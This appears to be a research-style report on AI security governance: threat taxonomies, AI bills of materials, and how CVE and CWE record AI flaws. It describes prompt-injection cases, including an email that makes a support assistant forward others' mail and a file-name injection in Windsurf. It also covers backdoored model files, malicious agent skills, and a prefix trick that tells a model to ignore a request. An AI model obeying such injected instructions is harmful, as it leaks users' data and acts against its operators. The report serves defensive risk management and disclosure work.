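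Huwyler (2025) wrote *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* to help risk managers, auditors, lawyers and boards express technical threats in financial terms. The taxonomy groups 53 sub-threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (the loss of accuracy as the world changes), supply chain, and threats to intellectual property. Each domain maps to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. A privacy failure, for instance, mainly causes a loss of confidentiality and a legal loss such as a fine.

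A risk team would begin with a domain and turn it into a concrete scenario, such as an outsider sending a prompt injection through an interface. It would then estimate how often the scenario happens and what each occurrence costs. If N attacks succeed in a year and the costs are X₁, X₂ and so on, the year's loss is

L = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

Since nobody knows N or the costs in advance, the team gives each a probability distribution and has a computer simulate thousands of years. The average simulated loss is the company's expected annual loss. To help decide how much money to set aside, the company can use the amount that losses do not exceed in 95 per cent of simulated years.

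Suppose the attack that makes the support assistant forward other people's mail succeeds about once every five years on average, each success is independent of the others, and each costs $40,000. The average annual loss is $8,000. The company loses nothing in about 82 per cent of years, but the loss it stays within in at least 95 per cent of years is $40,000, because about 16 per cent of years have one successful attack and only about 2 per cent have more. A company that set aside only $8,000 for the year would be $32,000 short if one attack succeeded.

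The arithmetic is standard in risk management, and the hard part is making the estimates. Huwyler suggests experts and historical data as sources but doesn't work through an estimate for any of the 53 sub-threats, so the paper shows where financial figures would go without establishing whether a company could find reliable ones.

Overlapping categories do more harm here than in OWASP's list. A risk team that adds up losses by domain could count the same $40,000 twice and set aside too much money, while a developer who reads about the same problem twice only loses a few minutes. Huwyler puts "tainted open-source models" under poisoning and "compromised pre-trained model" under supply chain, so an altered model that someone downloads belongs to both. Similarly, "oracle/extraction attacks" come under adversarial attacks, while "model extraction/theft" comes under intellectual property.

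### What 133 incidents can test

Huwyler tested the taxonomy on 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and classified all of them. Misuse accounted for 81 incidents (61 per cent), unreliable outputs for 36 (27 per cent) and supply chain for seven (5 per cent). The other six domains accounted for the remaining nine.

Classifying all 133 cases is a weak test of a taxonomy, because a single catch-all category would also pass it. A high score rules out obvious gaps, at least for the kinds of incident in the sample, but a taxonomy with overly broad categories can achieve it as easily as a good one.

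Misuse is a broad domain that includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation campaigns and employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. It mixes attacks on AI systems with attacks carried out with them, so the 61 per cent figure doesn't measure how often people attack systems like a company's support assistant. Labelling every incident "misuse" would match Huwyler's classification about six times out of ten.

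A better test would have two people classify the incidents separately and compare the results. Huwyler doesn't report a second classifier. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both assigned labels at random in Huwyler's proportions, they would agree about 45 per cent of the time, mainly because both would choose "misuse" so often. If they actually agreed on 70 per cent of the incidents, kappa would be only about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

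The paper's methods and results sections also contradict each other about the test. The methods section dates the incidents to 2019 through 2025 and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. The results section dates them to May 30 through November 17, 2025, lists misuse as the most common, and includes Huwyler's explanation for why there are so few cases of bias. The full-coverage result might still hold after a correction, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each threat occurs.

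The choice of database also matters, because each entry describes an alleged harm or near-harm, so a backdoor that nobody has triggered is unlikely to appear. Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill in the database's optional classification fields inconsistently, which would have made those fields a poor check on Huwyler's labels. They also found that most reports contain only basic details, which may have left much to the classifier's judgement.

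### Four incidents in three schemes

The table compares where an analyst could reasonably file four problems with the support assistant, using NIST's 2025 index and OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications.

| Incident | NIST | OWASP | Huwyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant forward other people's mail | Indirect prompt injection (.015); compromising connected resources (.039) | Prompt injection; excessive agency; sensitive information disclosure | Prompt injection, under misuse; personal data leakage, under privacy |
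| The company downloads a model with a backdoor | Model poisoning (.051); backdoor poisoning (.023) | Supply chain; data and model poisoning | Tainted open-source model, under poisoning; compromised pre-trained model, under supply chain |
| An outsider sends SQL to the LiteLLM gateway in place of a key | No entry | Supply chain | Vulnerable ML framework, under supply chain |
| The assistant invents a refund policy without any attacker | Out of scope | Misinformation | Factual hallucination, under unreliable outputs |

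The email could plausibly go in two or three categories in every scheme, so organisations that want to compare such incidents need a rule about which category comes first. The condition the company can most easily change is the assistant's permission to forward mail without asking anyone, and only OWASP has a category for it. NIST's index leaves out excessive permission because it isn't an attack. Huwyler's subtitle includes agentic AI, but none of the 53 sub-threats is an agent with too much power.

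NIST's index has no place for the gateway attack because its supply chain heading contains only model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues recognise that the damage from an attack can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure, but they wrote about attacks that exploit how models learn from data. They also deliberately leave out failures that happen without an attacker, such as the invented refund policy. A company that used only this taxonomy to plan its defences would miss the kind of attack that people have tried against LiteLLM and a common failure that can embarrass an assistant's owner.

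The OWASP list applies only to language models, so it doesn't cover a sticker that makes a car's image classifier misread a road sign. NIST and Huwyler both have categories for that attack. OWASP puts copying a model by querying it repeatedly under unbounded consumption, where a team worried about theft might not think to look.

### Does mathematics rule out a complete list?

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls that keep an AI system within its owner's policy. Vassilev, the lead author of the 2025 taxonomy, presents the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement about numbers. The result might also seem to imply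 that no finite list of attacks can be complete.

Vassilev considers a policy that blocks unacceptable prompts and a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. The main theorem is that every checker has some true statement about the blocked prompts that it can't verify. The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

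1. Choose a number n. For a blocked prompt x, take the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
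4. This search program has a fixed length plus the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write down n. For a large enough n, the total is less than n.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, which contradicts the statement that the checker had just verified. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of these true statements.

Vassilev next concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the unverifiable statement, which is about the length of computer programs. A guardrail can block a bomb-making request without knowing the length of the shortest program that would print it. Vassilev also defines unacceptable prompts as those that the policy blocks, so the guardrail has already stopped every prompt in the theorem. The search in step 3 needs a way to recognise those prompts, yet the proof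 is supposed to show that no program can do this reliably.

A guardrail that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample to the broad claim, because it is finite and lets nothing through. It is also useless, so a convincing impossibility result would have to require that the system still answer acceptable prompts, and Vassilev's theorem does not include this condition.

Vassilev gives a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, and short programs may be able to output all the blocked ones. If they can, the statement in step 1 is false for every prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this false statement as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

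Vassilev's practical advice is still good. It is to search constantly for new hostile prompts, update the guardrails when someone finds one, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The paper cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time, which is a much better reason to follow this advice than the theorem. Without relying on a theorem, OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system on the assumption that the model will eventually follow a hostile instruction.

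The proof is even less relevant to lists of attack categories, because a finite set of categories can cover infinitely many cases, just as "odd" and "even" cover all whole numbers. "Prompt injection", for example, includes hostile prompts that nobody has written yet. Taxonomies fall behind because people build systems that the taxonomies weren't designed to cover. NIST needed a new index for agents in 2026 because companies had given language models tools.

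Lists of individual prompts, however, can never be complete. In a minor step of the paper, Vassilev proves that there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts by putting a harmless request about the weather, and an instruction to ignore that request, in front of a hostile prompt. The longer prompt can have the same effect, and an attacker can repeat the process indefinitely. A filter that looks for exact copies of known attacks would miss every new version.

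## How are the components of an AI system inventoried?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, their versions, their makers and their dependencies on one another. Manufacturers have long kept such lists for physical parts. Software companies need them because most programs contain other people's code, which often contains code from still other people. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The vulnerable code was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects, so many of the people responsible for them could not easily find out that they had it.

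The company with the support assistant has the same problem with LiteLLM, which was installed as a dependency of its orchestration library. An SBOM would list the library and, beneath it, LiteLLM with its version number. When a CVE record lists the vulnerable versions, the company can search the SBOM instead of asking every developer.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) to include models, their datasets and training records, prompt templates, the tools a model can call and the model services that other companies host. Government documents usually call it an "SBOM for AI". It still lists ordinary software components, since an AI system also depends on a server, a database and many libraries.

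### What belongs on the list

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the nearest thing to an international baseline for inventorying software in general. CISA published it with 17 partner agencies on July 29, and it replaces a US list from 2021. It has 17 data fields, ten of which are new. Nine of the 17 describe the inventory itself, including who compiled it, when and with which tool. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence and dependencies, plus a hash (a kind of fingerprint of a file) and the method used to compute it.

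The inventory should cover every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. If a value is missing, whoever compiles the inventory should state whether it is unknown or withheld. CISA wants readers to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect a product if the vulnerable component isn't on the list, and they can't safely do that if the list has unmarked gaps.

CISA applies these fields to AI software but adds none for AI, and two of its rules fit models badly. An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, and a model file often holds only numbers. The hash field is for an "executable component artifact", and such a file is arguably not executable. A supplier could therefore leave out the model and still claim to meet the baseline. CISA recognises that AI systems may have components its fields don't capture, and refers readers to guidance from the G7 countries.

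The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published that guidance in May. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, had introduced a first outline eleven months earlier. The guidance is voluntary and has 50 elements in seven clusters. The last column below gives examples for the support assistant.

| Cluster | Elements | What the company might record |
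|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the inventory, when and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The assistant's parts, and the route a customer's message takes through them |
| Models | 13 | The language model's name, version, producer, hash, training method and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the training data came from, and whether it includes personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the model; a link to a hardware inventory |
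| Security properties | 4 | Access controls and filters against prompt injection |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of robustness tests; uptime |

The guidance's 50 elements cover models and data thoroughly, but none is for prompt templates. The company could list its template under "other software tools and components", but nothing in the guidance would remind it to. Tools fall under the same heading, and outside services appear in the description of the system's data flow.

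The working group also considered an element for how much an AI system can decide or do on its own. It recognised that this autonomy affects how much damage a compromise can cause, but left the element out because countries may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety rules. This is a serious omission for the support assistant, because the company could fill in all 50 elements and still not record that the assistant may forward mail without asking anyone. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says it expects the guidance to change as AI develops.

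### CycloneDX and SPDX

CISA names two widely used formats for inventories. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) began in 2011 as a way to track software licences. OWASP released CycloneDX in 2018 with security in mind. According to Zhang and colleagues, CycloneDX added fields for models and data in version 1.5, in June 2023, and SPDX followed in version 3.0. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) makes CycloneDX 1.7 a formal standard and includes machine learning models in its scope.

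A CycloneDX file has few required fields. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires the format's name and the specification version at the top level, while the inventory's serial number is optional. Each component has a type, which for a model is "machine-learning-model". A component of this type should have a model card, a structured description of the model's intended uses, training and limitations. No other type may have one, according to the schema text in the documentation of SBoM, a software library for working with these files.

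CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* illustrates the main fields with a text-to-speech model. The model card gives the learning method, the task, the architecture, and the input and output formats. It also points to the training data, which has its own entry in the inventory. A separate "pedigree" field names the model's ancestor, which predicts speech sounds, and links to the ancestor's model card and to a record of how its developers made it.

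An entry for the support assistant's model file could look like the one below, in which all names and numbers are invented. In this example, the company downloaded a compressed copy of an open-weight model from Hugging Face, where someone other than the original developer had uploaded it.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
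      "name": "helper-8b-4bit",
      "version": "1.2",
      "hashes": [
        {
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "3b7e1f0a9c5d2e8846b1d07fa2c93e5518f6a4dc70b92e1385cf64a7de01b92c"
        }
      ],
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-uploads/helper-8b-4bit@7d1e0c5a9b3f4e2867c0d1a5b8e94f3620ac7b1d",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
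            "name": "helper-8b",
            "version": "1.2"
          }
        ],
        "notes": "Uploader compressed the original to 4 bits per parameter."
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text-generation",
          "architectureFamily": "transformer",
          "datasets": [
            {
              "type": "dataset",
              "name": "Training data",
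              "description": "Unknown: the developer has published no list."
            }
          ]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The company can compute the hash itself, but it has to trust the uploader about the ancestor. It can't fill in the training data at all, which will be common for companies that use other people's models.

SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles, or sets of fields, for AI and for datasets. The AI profile covers a model's type, training, settings, known limitations and energy use. It also records whether a system can act without human involvement, a detail the G7 guidance doesn't include. The dataset profile covers size, collection method, known biases and the presence of sensitive personal information. A "trained on" relationship can connect a model to a dataset.

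### Identifiers, and why they fail for models

To look up a component in a database, a company needs an identifier that the database also uses. CISA and the G7 guidance call for at least one identifier and mention three main kinds.

- **CPE** (Common Platform Enumeration) is a standard naming scheme that gives a product's vendor, name and version. NVD uses it to state which products a flaw affects.
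- A **package URL**, or purl, gives the place a package comes from, its name and its version. For example, pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.0 means version 1.82.0 of LiteLLM from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.
- A **cryptographic hash** is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different string, and with a good method nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one.

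These identifiers work well for LiteLLM because everyone who installs the same package of version 1.82.0 gets the same files. Models are harder to identify this way because people constantly make altered copies of them. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data. Compression stores each parameter with less precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Either process changes much of the file and gives it a completely different hash. Two people who compress the same model with different tools will also get different hashes.

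The assigned names don't help much either, because a copy uploaded under a new account gets a new package URL. It has a CPE name only if someone registers one, which is unlikely for a hobbyist's copy.

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in the original helper-8b and publish the model's hash and package URL. The company's compressed copy may well have the same backdoor, but searching the company's inventory for either identifier would find nothing. The ancestor field is the only link between the copy and the original, and it works only if the person who made the copy named the parent correctly.

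Official guidance is inconsistent about how to record the link between a model and the one it was derived from. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs in order to operate, which doesn't cover the parent of a compressed model, because the compressed model runs without it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group widens the definition to include a component that is "largely derived" from another, and asks for a model's predecessor in the general description of the model. A separate field would be much easier for a program to search than a description that also covers intended uses and limitations. CISA also wants one producer for each component, while the G7 guidance allows several, so that both the original developer and the company that fine-tuned the model can be listed.

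Old compiled programs whose source code is unavailable pose a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues describe GrizzlyBay, a tool that compares features of an unknown program with a database of known components. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar inputs tend to produce similar values. A comparable tool for AI models could identify a model's probable parent from its parameters, though a probable match is weaker evidence than an exact hash match.

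Hosted models are even harder to inventory. Suppose the company sends its most difficult customer questions through LiteLLM to a model on another company's servers. It never receives the model file, so it can't compute a hash, and under both sets of guidance it should mark the value as unknown. It knows the name of the model it requests, but the provider may replace the model behind that name or change the filters around it, leaving the inventory out of date with no visible sign. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change. Using these reduces the problem, but the company still has to trust the provider to keep that promise.

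CISA discusses the same difficulty for cloud software in general. Providers change it so often that sending a new inventory each time could overwhelm both providers and customers. One suggestion is to let customers' programs request a snapshot whenever they need one. This would work for hosted models if providers were willing to disclose enough, but customers have no technical way to make them do so.

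### Proving that an entry is true

Anyone can write "trained on licensed data" in an inventory. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a Trusted AI Bill of Materials that would let others check parts of such a record. It relies on digital signatures, which show who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since. The method builds a chain from the data to the running system:

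1. The people preparing the training data record each dataset's source, licence and hash, and sign the record. They group the datasets for one model into a "data pack".
2. The developers sign the training code and its SBOM, which refers to known vulnerabilities.
3. A record of the trained system connects the data pack to the training code. The resulting model parameters get their own signed hash and a link to a configuration record, which names the training data.
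4. A final record connects the configuration to the code that runs the model for users.

A customer can then recompute the hashes and follow the signatures back from the running system to the datasets. If a training library turns out to have a serious flaw, a developer can follow the links forward to find every model that depended on it.

Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering and tracing the effects of a vulnerability. They rate TAIBOM best on all four. However, the comparison lists features but includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how much tampering TAIBOM would catch or how much work it would create.

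The comparison is also too harsh on the existing formats. Safronov and colleagues write that CycloneDX has no systematic way to tie a dataset to a model, but CycloneDX's text-to-speech example does so with a simple reference. They describe datasets in SPDX as generic files or packages, although SPDX 3.0 has a profile for them. TAIBOM's real advantage is that it requires signatures on every part of the chain, whereas the reference in CycloneDX's example only records the connection.

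The claim about poisoning needs the most caution, because a signed hash only shows whether someone has changed a dataset since it was signed. If an attacker planted false pages on a website before the developers collected it, the developers would sign those pages too, and every later check would succeed. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure" and that the method assumes honest data providers. They leave to future work how to withdraw signatures when a component turns out to be bad.

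Size is another difficulty. Signing a petabyte of data is slow, so Safronov and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of blocks. If the check covers a random fraction f of the blocks, and an attacker has changed k of them, the chance of missing every change is roughly

(1 − f)^k.

With a 1 per cent sample, the check would miss a single altered block 99 per cent of the time and all of a hundred altered blocks about 37 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows which blocks are in the sample can avoid them. Sampling is a reasonable way to detect accidental damage across a large dataset, but a poor defence against someone who needs to change only a few documents.

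The chain for the support assistant would probably be short. If the developer of helper-8b published no signed records of its data, the company could verify nothing earlier than the finished model.

### Inventories of agent skills

The support assistant's email and ticket tools belong in its inventory too, and many companies now install such tools from public marketplaces. An agent skill is a third-party extension that gives an AI agent a new ability, such as searching the web or querying a database. It may consist of code, configuration or written instructions. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a campaign in early 2026 in which attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The skills installed a program that steals passwords and other credentials. The security firm Koi Security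 found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then available.

Bhardwaj proposes an Agent Skill Bill of Materials, which a tool called SkillFortify generates in CycloneDX format so that companies can use it with their existing software. A useful inventory of skills must cover what each one can do as well as its name and version. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool declares the form of its inputs and outputs but not the resources it needs. A skill described as a file search tool might also be able to run any command on the machine. SkillFortify analyses a skill's code without running it and checks whether the skill could get more access than it declares, with access ranked as none, read, write or admin.

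Bhardwaj tested how well SkillFortify detects malicious skills, using 270 malicious and 270 harmless ones. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15 per cent. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, with recall R, the share of malicious skills that the tool flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

SkillFortify's precision was 100 per cent, so its recall must have been about 92.6 per cent, which means it caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills.

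That is a good result on this collection, but malicious skills are much rarer in real marketplaces. Bhardwaj cites a scan of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. Zero false alarms in 270 harmless skills is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, scanning all 98,380 skills would produce nearly a thousand false alarms and about 145 correct detections.

The paper also contradicts itself about why the tool works. According to the introduction, analyzing how information moves through a skill reveals attacks that pattern matching misses, but according to the abstract, this analysis found nothing that pattern matching had not already found.

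None of these results measures the inventory itself. The test of malicious skills doesn't show whether the bill of materials lists every installed skill or records its permissions correctly, which a company would also want to know.

### How accurate are the lists?

Most companies generate inventories with software, because nobody could keep thousands of entries up to date by hand. The studies that Zhang and colleagues review found substantial errors even for ordinary programs:

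- Seven tools, run on 50 popular projects in the programming language Rust, consistently found fewer components than the language's own package manager had recorded.
- Four tools, run on 1,000 packaged applications, gave little or no information about suppliers, and none identified every package.
- In inventories of Python projects from Microsoft's tool, an average of 13.71 per cent of libraries appeared more than once.
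- Only 7 per cent of the inventory files in a study of 186 open-source projects had all the fields on the 2021 US list.

CISA is more optimistic, writing that data quality has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect an SBOM to be accurate. Some of the studies may predate the improvement, but the evidence in the survey gives a company little reason to skip its own checks, especially now that the baseline has ten more fields. CISA's guidance can't establish whether a particular inventory is accurate. A valid signature confirms only that nobody has altered the list since its author signed it, and the guidance leaves tests of completeness out of scope, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out.

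These studies tested inventories of ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues describe the adoption of inventories for AI models as still at an early stage. One project built a collection from 55,997 public code repositories that use PyTorch, a popular framework for neural networks, and recorded the libraries, pre-trained models and custom modules in each. This shows that researchers can gather AI inventories on a large scale when the code identifies the model it loads.

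An engineer at the support assistant's company may have copied the model file onto a server by hand. Many tools could then miss it, because they depend on package managers' records, which wouldn't list it. Zhang and colleagues report the same weakness for software that loads components only while it runs, and some newer tools monitor the running program to find those components. An AIBOM tool would also have to search the server's storage, and even then it couldn't identify the data used to train the model.

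### What the law requires

CISA's list and the G7 guidance create no legal duties, but the European Union's (2024) Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software products, requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the components it uses directly.

The European Union is applying the Act in three stages. The provisions on the bodies that assess products took effect on June 11, 2026. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The rest of the Act, including the SBOM requirement, applies from December 11, 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet these remaining requirements only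 if they are substantially modified afterwards, but the reporting duty covers older products too. A company that breaks the main security requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Official text | Status | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, July 2026 | Voluntary | Covers AI software, but has no model fields and allows the omission of non-code files | No fields |
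| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, May 2026 | Voluntary | 13 elements | 10 elements |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding; SBOM duty from December 2027 | Unclear | Apparently not |

The uncertainty about models comes from the Act's definition of an SBOM, which refers to components in the "software elements" of a product. A regulator could reasonably treat a model file as software, because the product doesn't work without it, or as data that the software reads. Training datasets more clearly fall outside the definition, because they normally stay with the developer and don't form part of the product, and because the Act defines a component as software or hardware.

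The legal minimum is also weaker than CISA's minimum for ordinary code. A manufacturer that sold the support assistant as a product would have to list the orchestration library but could leave out LiteLLM, a dependency of that library. Its customers would then be no better prepared for the attacks of April 2026 than without an inventory.

Customers may not see the list anyway. The explainer *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* notes that a manufacturer doesn't have to publish it and must hand it over only when the authorities make a reasoned request. A company that wants a supplier's inventory will usually have to require it in the contract. A White House budget office memorandum of January 23, 2026, which TechInformed describes, allows US government agencies to require by contract that suppliers provide a current SBOM on request, but doesn't oblige them to.

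## How are flaws in AI systems recorded and scored?

An inventory shows the company which components its support assistant contains. To learn which of them are dangerous, the company also needs their flaws to be recorded under searchable names. For ordinary software, the CVE Program issues an identifier, an analyst picks the matching type of weakness from CWE, and someone calculates a severity score. The same process works for the many AI flaws that occur in a product with versions and a fix. Faults in what a model has learned are harder to handle this way.

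### When an AI flaw gets a CVE record

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. On February 18, 2025, it published guidance on how this definition applies to AI, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*. According to minutes of the CVE Board, a working group's draft of the guidance concentrated on prompt injection and on deserialization bugs, in which a program runs hidden code while loading a saved model. The group told the board that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

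NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* uses that observation to propose two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that breaks a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA argues that the answer to both is almost always no.

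A bug in an inference server is easy to record. Suppose a malformed request makes the support assistant's server run a program the attacker chose. The server is a product, the bug affects certain versions, and the maintainers can release a corrected one. Keller notes in *No CVE, no problem?* that flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, have received CVE identifiers in the normal way.

Prompt injection can also qualify for a CVE record if it affects a published product. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the database of a separate vulnerability-numbering initiative, reproduces several such records. One, CVE-2024-3303, concerns GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private task. The record lists GitLab as the affected product, along with the vulnerable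 versions and the versions customers should upgrade to (17.6.5, 17.7.4, 17.8.2 or later). It doesn't need to name the language model, because GitLab could repair its product without changing the model.

Another record, CVE-2025-36730, covers the coding tool Windsurf. Version 1.10.7 added file names to the user's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in a file name and the tool would follow them.

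Bias in a model's weights (its trained parameters) falls outside CVE. If the support assistant gives worse answers to customers who write in imperfect English, the fault is serious but involves no attacker and no security breach. NVIDIA groups bias with memorised training data and susceptibility to misleading inputs, and calls all three statistical behaviours that the surrounding application has to control.

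That grouping is convincing for bias but less so for memorised data. A model that outputs a customer's medical history has disclosed confidential information, even if its developers consider such output normal. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query because the application failed to filter it. But nobody can reliably restrict access to one memorised record in a model the way an administrator can restrict access to a database table. The application can block some of the questions that would reveal the record, but only the model's developer can remove it.

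NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate backdoors. The poisoned weights are a specific file that behaves badly in a reproducible way, so users could use an identifier to avoid that file. Even here, NVIDIA often prefers checks on where a model came from. An identifier would also reach only some affected users, because compressed and fine-tuned copies have different hashes and names.

| Flaw | Is there a product with a fix? | Likely record |
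|---|---|---|
| Bug in an inference server | Yes | CVE |
| Prompt injection in a published product | Usually | CVE, if the vendor or another assigner accepts it |
| Prompt injection through the company's own prompt template | Only inside the company | None |
| Backdoor in a model's weights | The fix is to stop using the model | Disputed |
| Bias in a model's weights | Perhaps a retrained model | No CVE |

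### What vendors will accept

Whether a flaw gets a record also depends on who would have to write it. Many large vendors are CVE Numbering Authorities, which may assign identifiers for flaws in their own products. OpenAI is one of them. It generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, such as an application that customers install, but generally not for flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). It also excludes misconfigurations, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), hallucinations and policy bypasses, and has other reporting channels for the last three.

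A practical reason to leave server-side flaws out of CVE records is that customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its servers. But without these records, customers can't look up past problems when they choose a supplier, or check whether an attacker could have read their data before the repair. Keller notes that researchers' prompt injections against ChatGPT did not receive CVE identifiers. Microsoft, by contrast, publishes records for important flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. The number of CVE records for each company is therefore a poor measure of whose AI is safer.

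Researchers who read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in 2025 found that 36 per cent offered no established channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks explicitly. Vendors generally accepted reports about data access, authorisation and model extraction, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. The researchers classed 46 vendors as having clarified their position on AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.

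These findings cover only written policies, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention a type of flaw may well act on a good report of it. Accepting a report is also a separate decision from assigning an identifier. For example, many vendors want reports of model extraction, but NVIDIA argues that it shouldn't get a CVE because any model with unrestricted access can be extracted.

Someone who finds a way to hijack the support assistant may have several places to report it but no guarantee of a public record. The model's developer can call it a jailbreak, the maintainers of the orchestration library can say their code worked as documented, and the company may change its prompt without disclosing the flaw.

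### The weaknesses CWE can name

A CVE record normally includes a CWE number for the type of mistake behind the flaw. CWE version 4.20, released on April 30, 2026, collected the types relevant to AI in view 1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience. This one contained 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses, and only four of the 17 were specific to AI.

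| Entry | The mistake | Advice on using it for real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | An automated recogniser doesn't detect or handle inputs altered to mislead it | A broad "class", where CWE prefers narrower "base" entries |
| CWE-1426 | A product doesn't adequately check what a generative model produces | Discouraged |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts so that the model confuses outside input with the developer's instructions | Allowed, with a caution |
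| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many errors | A base entry, the preferred level |

CWE-1039 would cover an image classifier that a sticker on a road sign can fool. CWE-1434, which CWE added in September 2025, would cover a support assistant whose settings make its answers so random that it regularly invents policies.

The other two entries are harder to apply. CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* permits analysts to use CWE-1427 for real vulnerabilities, and the GitLab and Windsurf records both cite it. However, a comment warns that a different weakness might be the root cause of jailbreaking or indirect prompt injection. The email that tells the support assistant to forward other people's mail is an indirect injection, so CWE-1427 may be the wrong entry for it, even though it seems the obvious choice. The entry's longer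 description makes this less clear because it discusses malicious text from outside sources such as Wikipedia.

In its April 2025 text for CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, CWE discourages any use of the entry because analysts often misread it and it may change. CWE suggests three older weaknesses instead. CWE-94 applies when a product passes a model's output straight to something that runs code, and CWE-116 applies when the product should have encoded the output before displaying it. For most prompt injections, CWE suggests CWE-77, command injection, even though CWE-1427 already existed. Two careful analysts could therefore give the same flaw different numbers, but a search for command injection and all its subtypes would find both because CWE-1427 is listed as a child of CWE-77.

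The repairs in the CWE-1427 entry may not work for every program. In one example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after the second number. The repair is to accept only text in the form of a CWE number. This works well only because valid input has a fixed form, which customers' emails do not.

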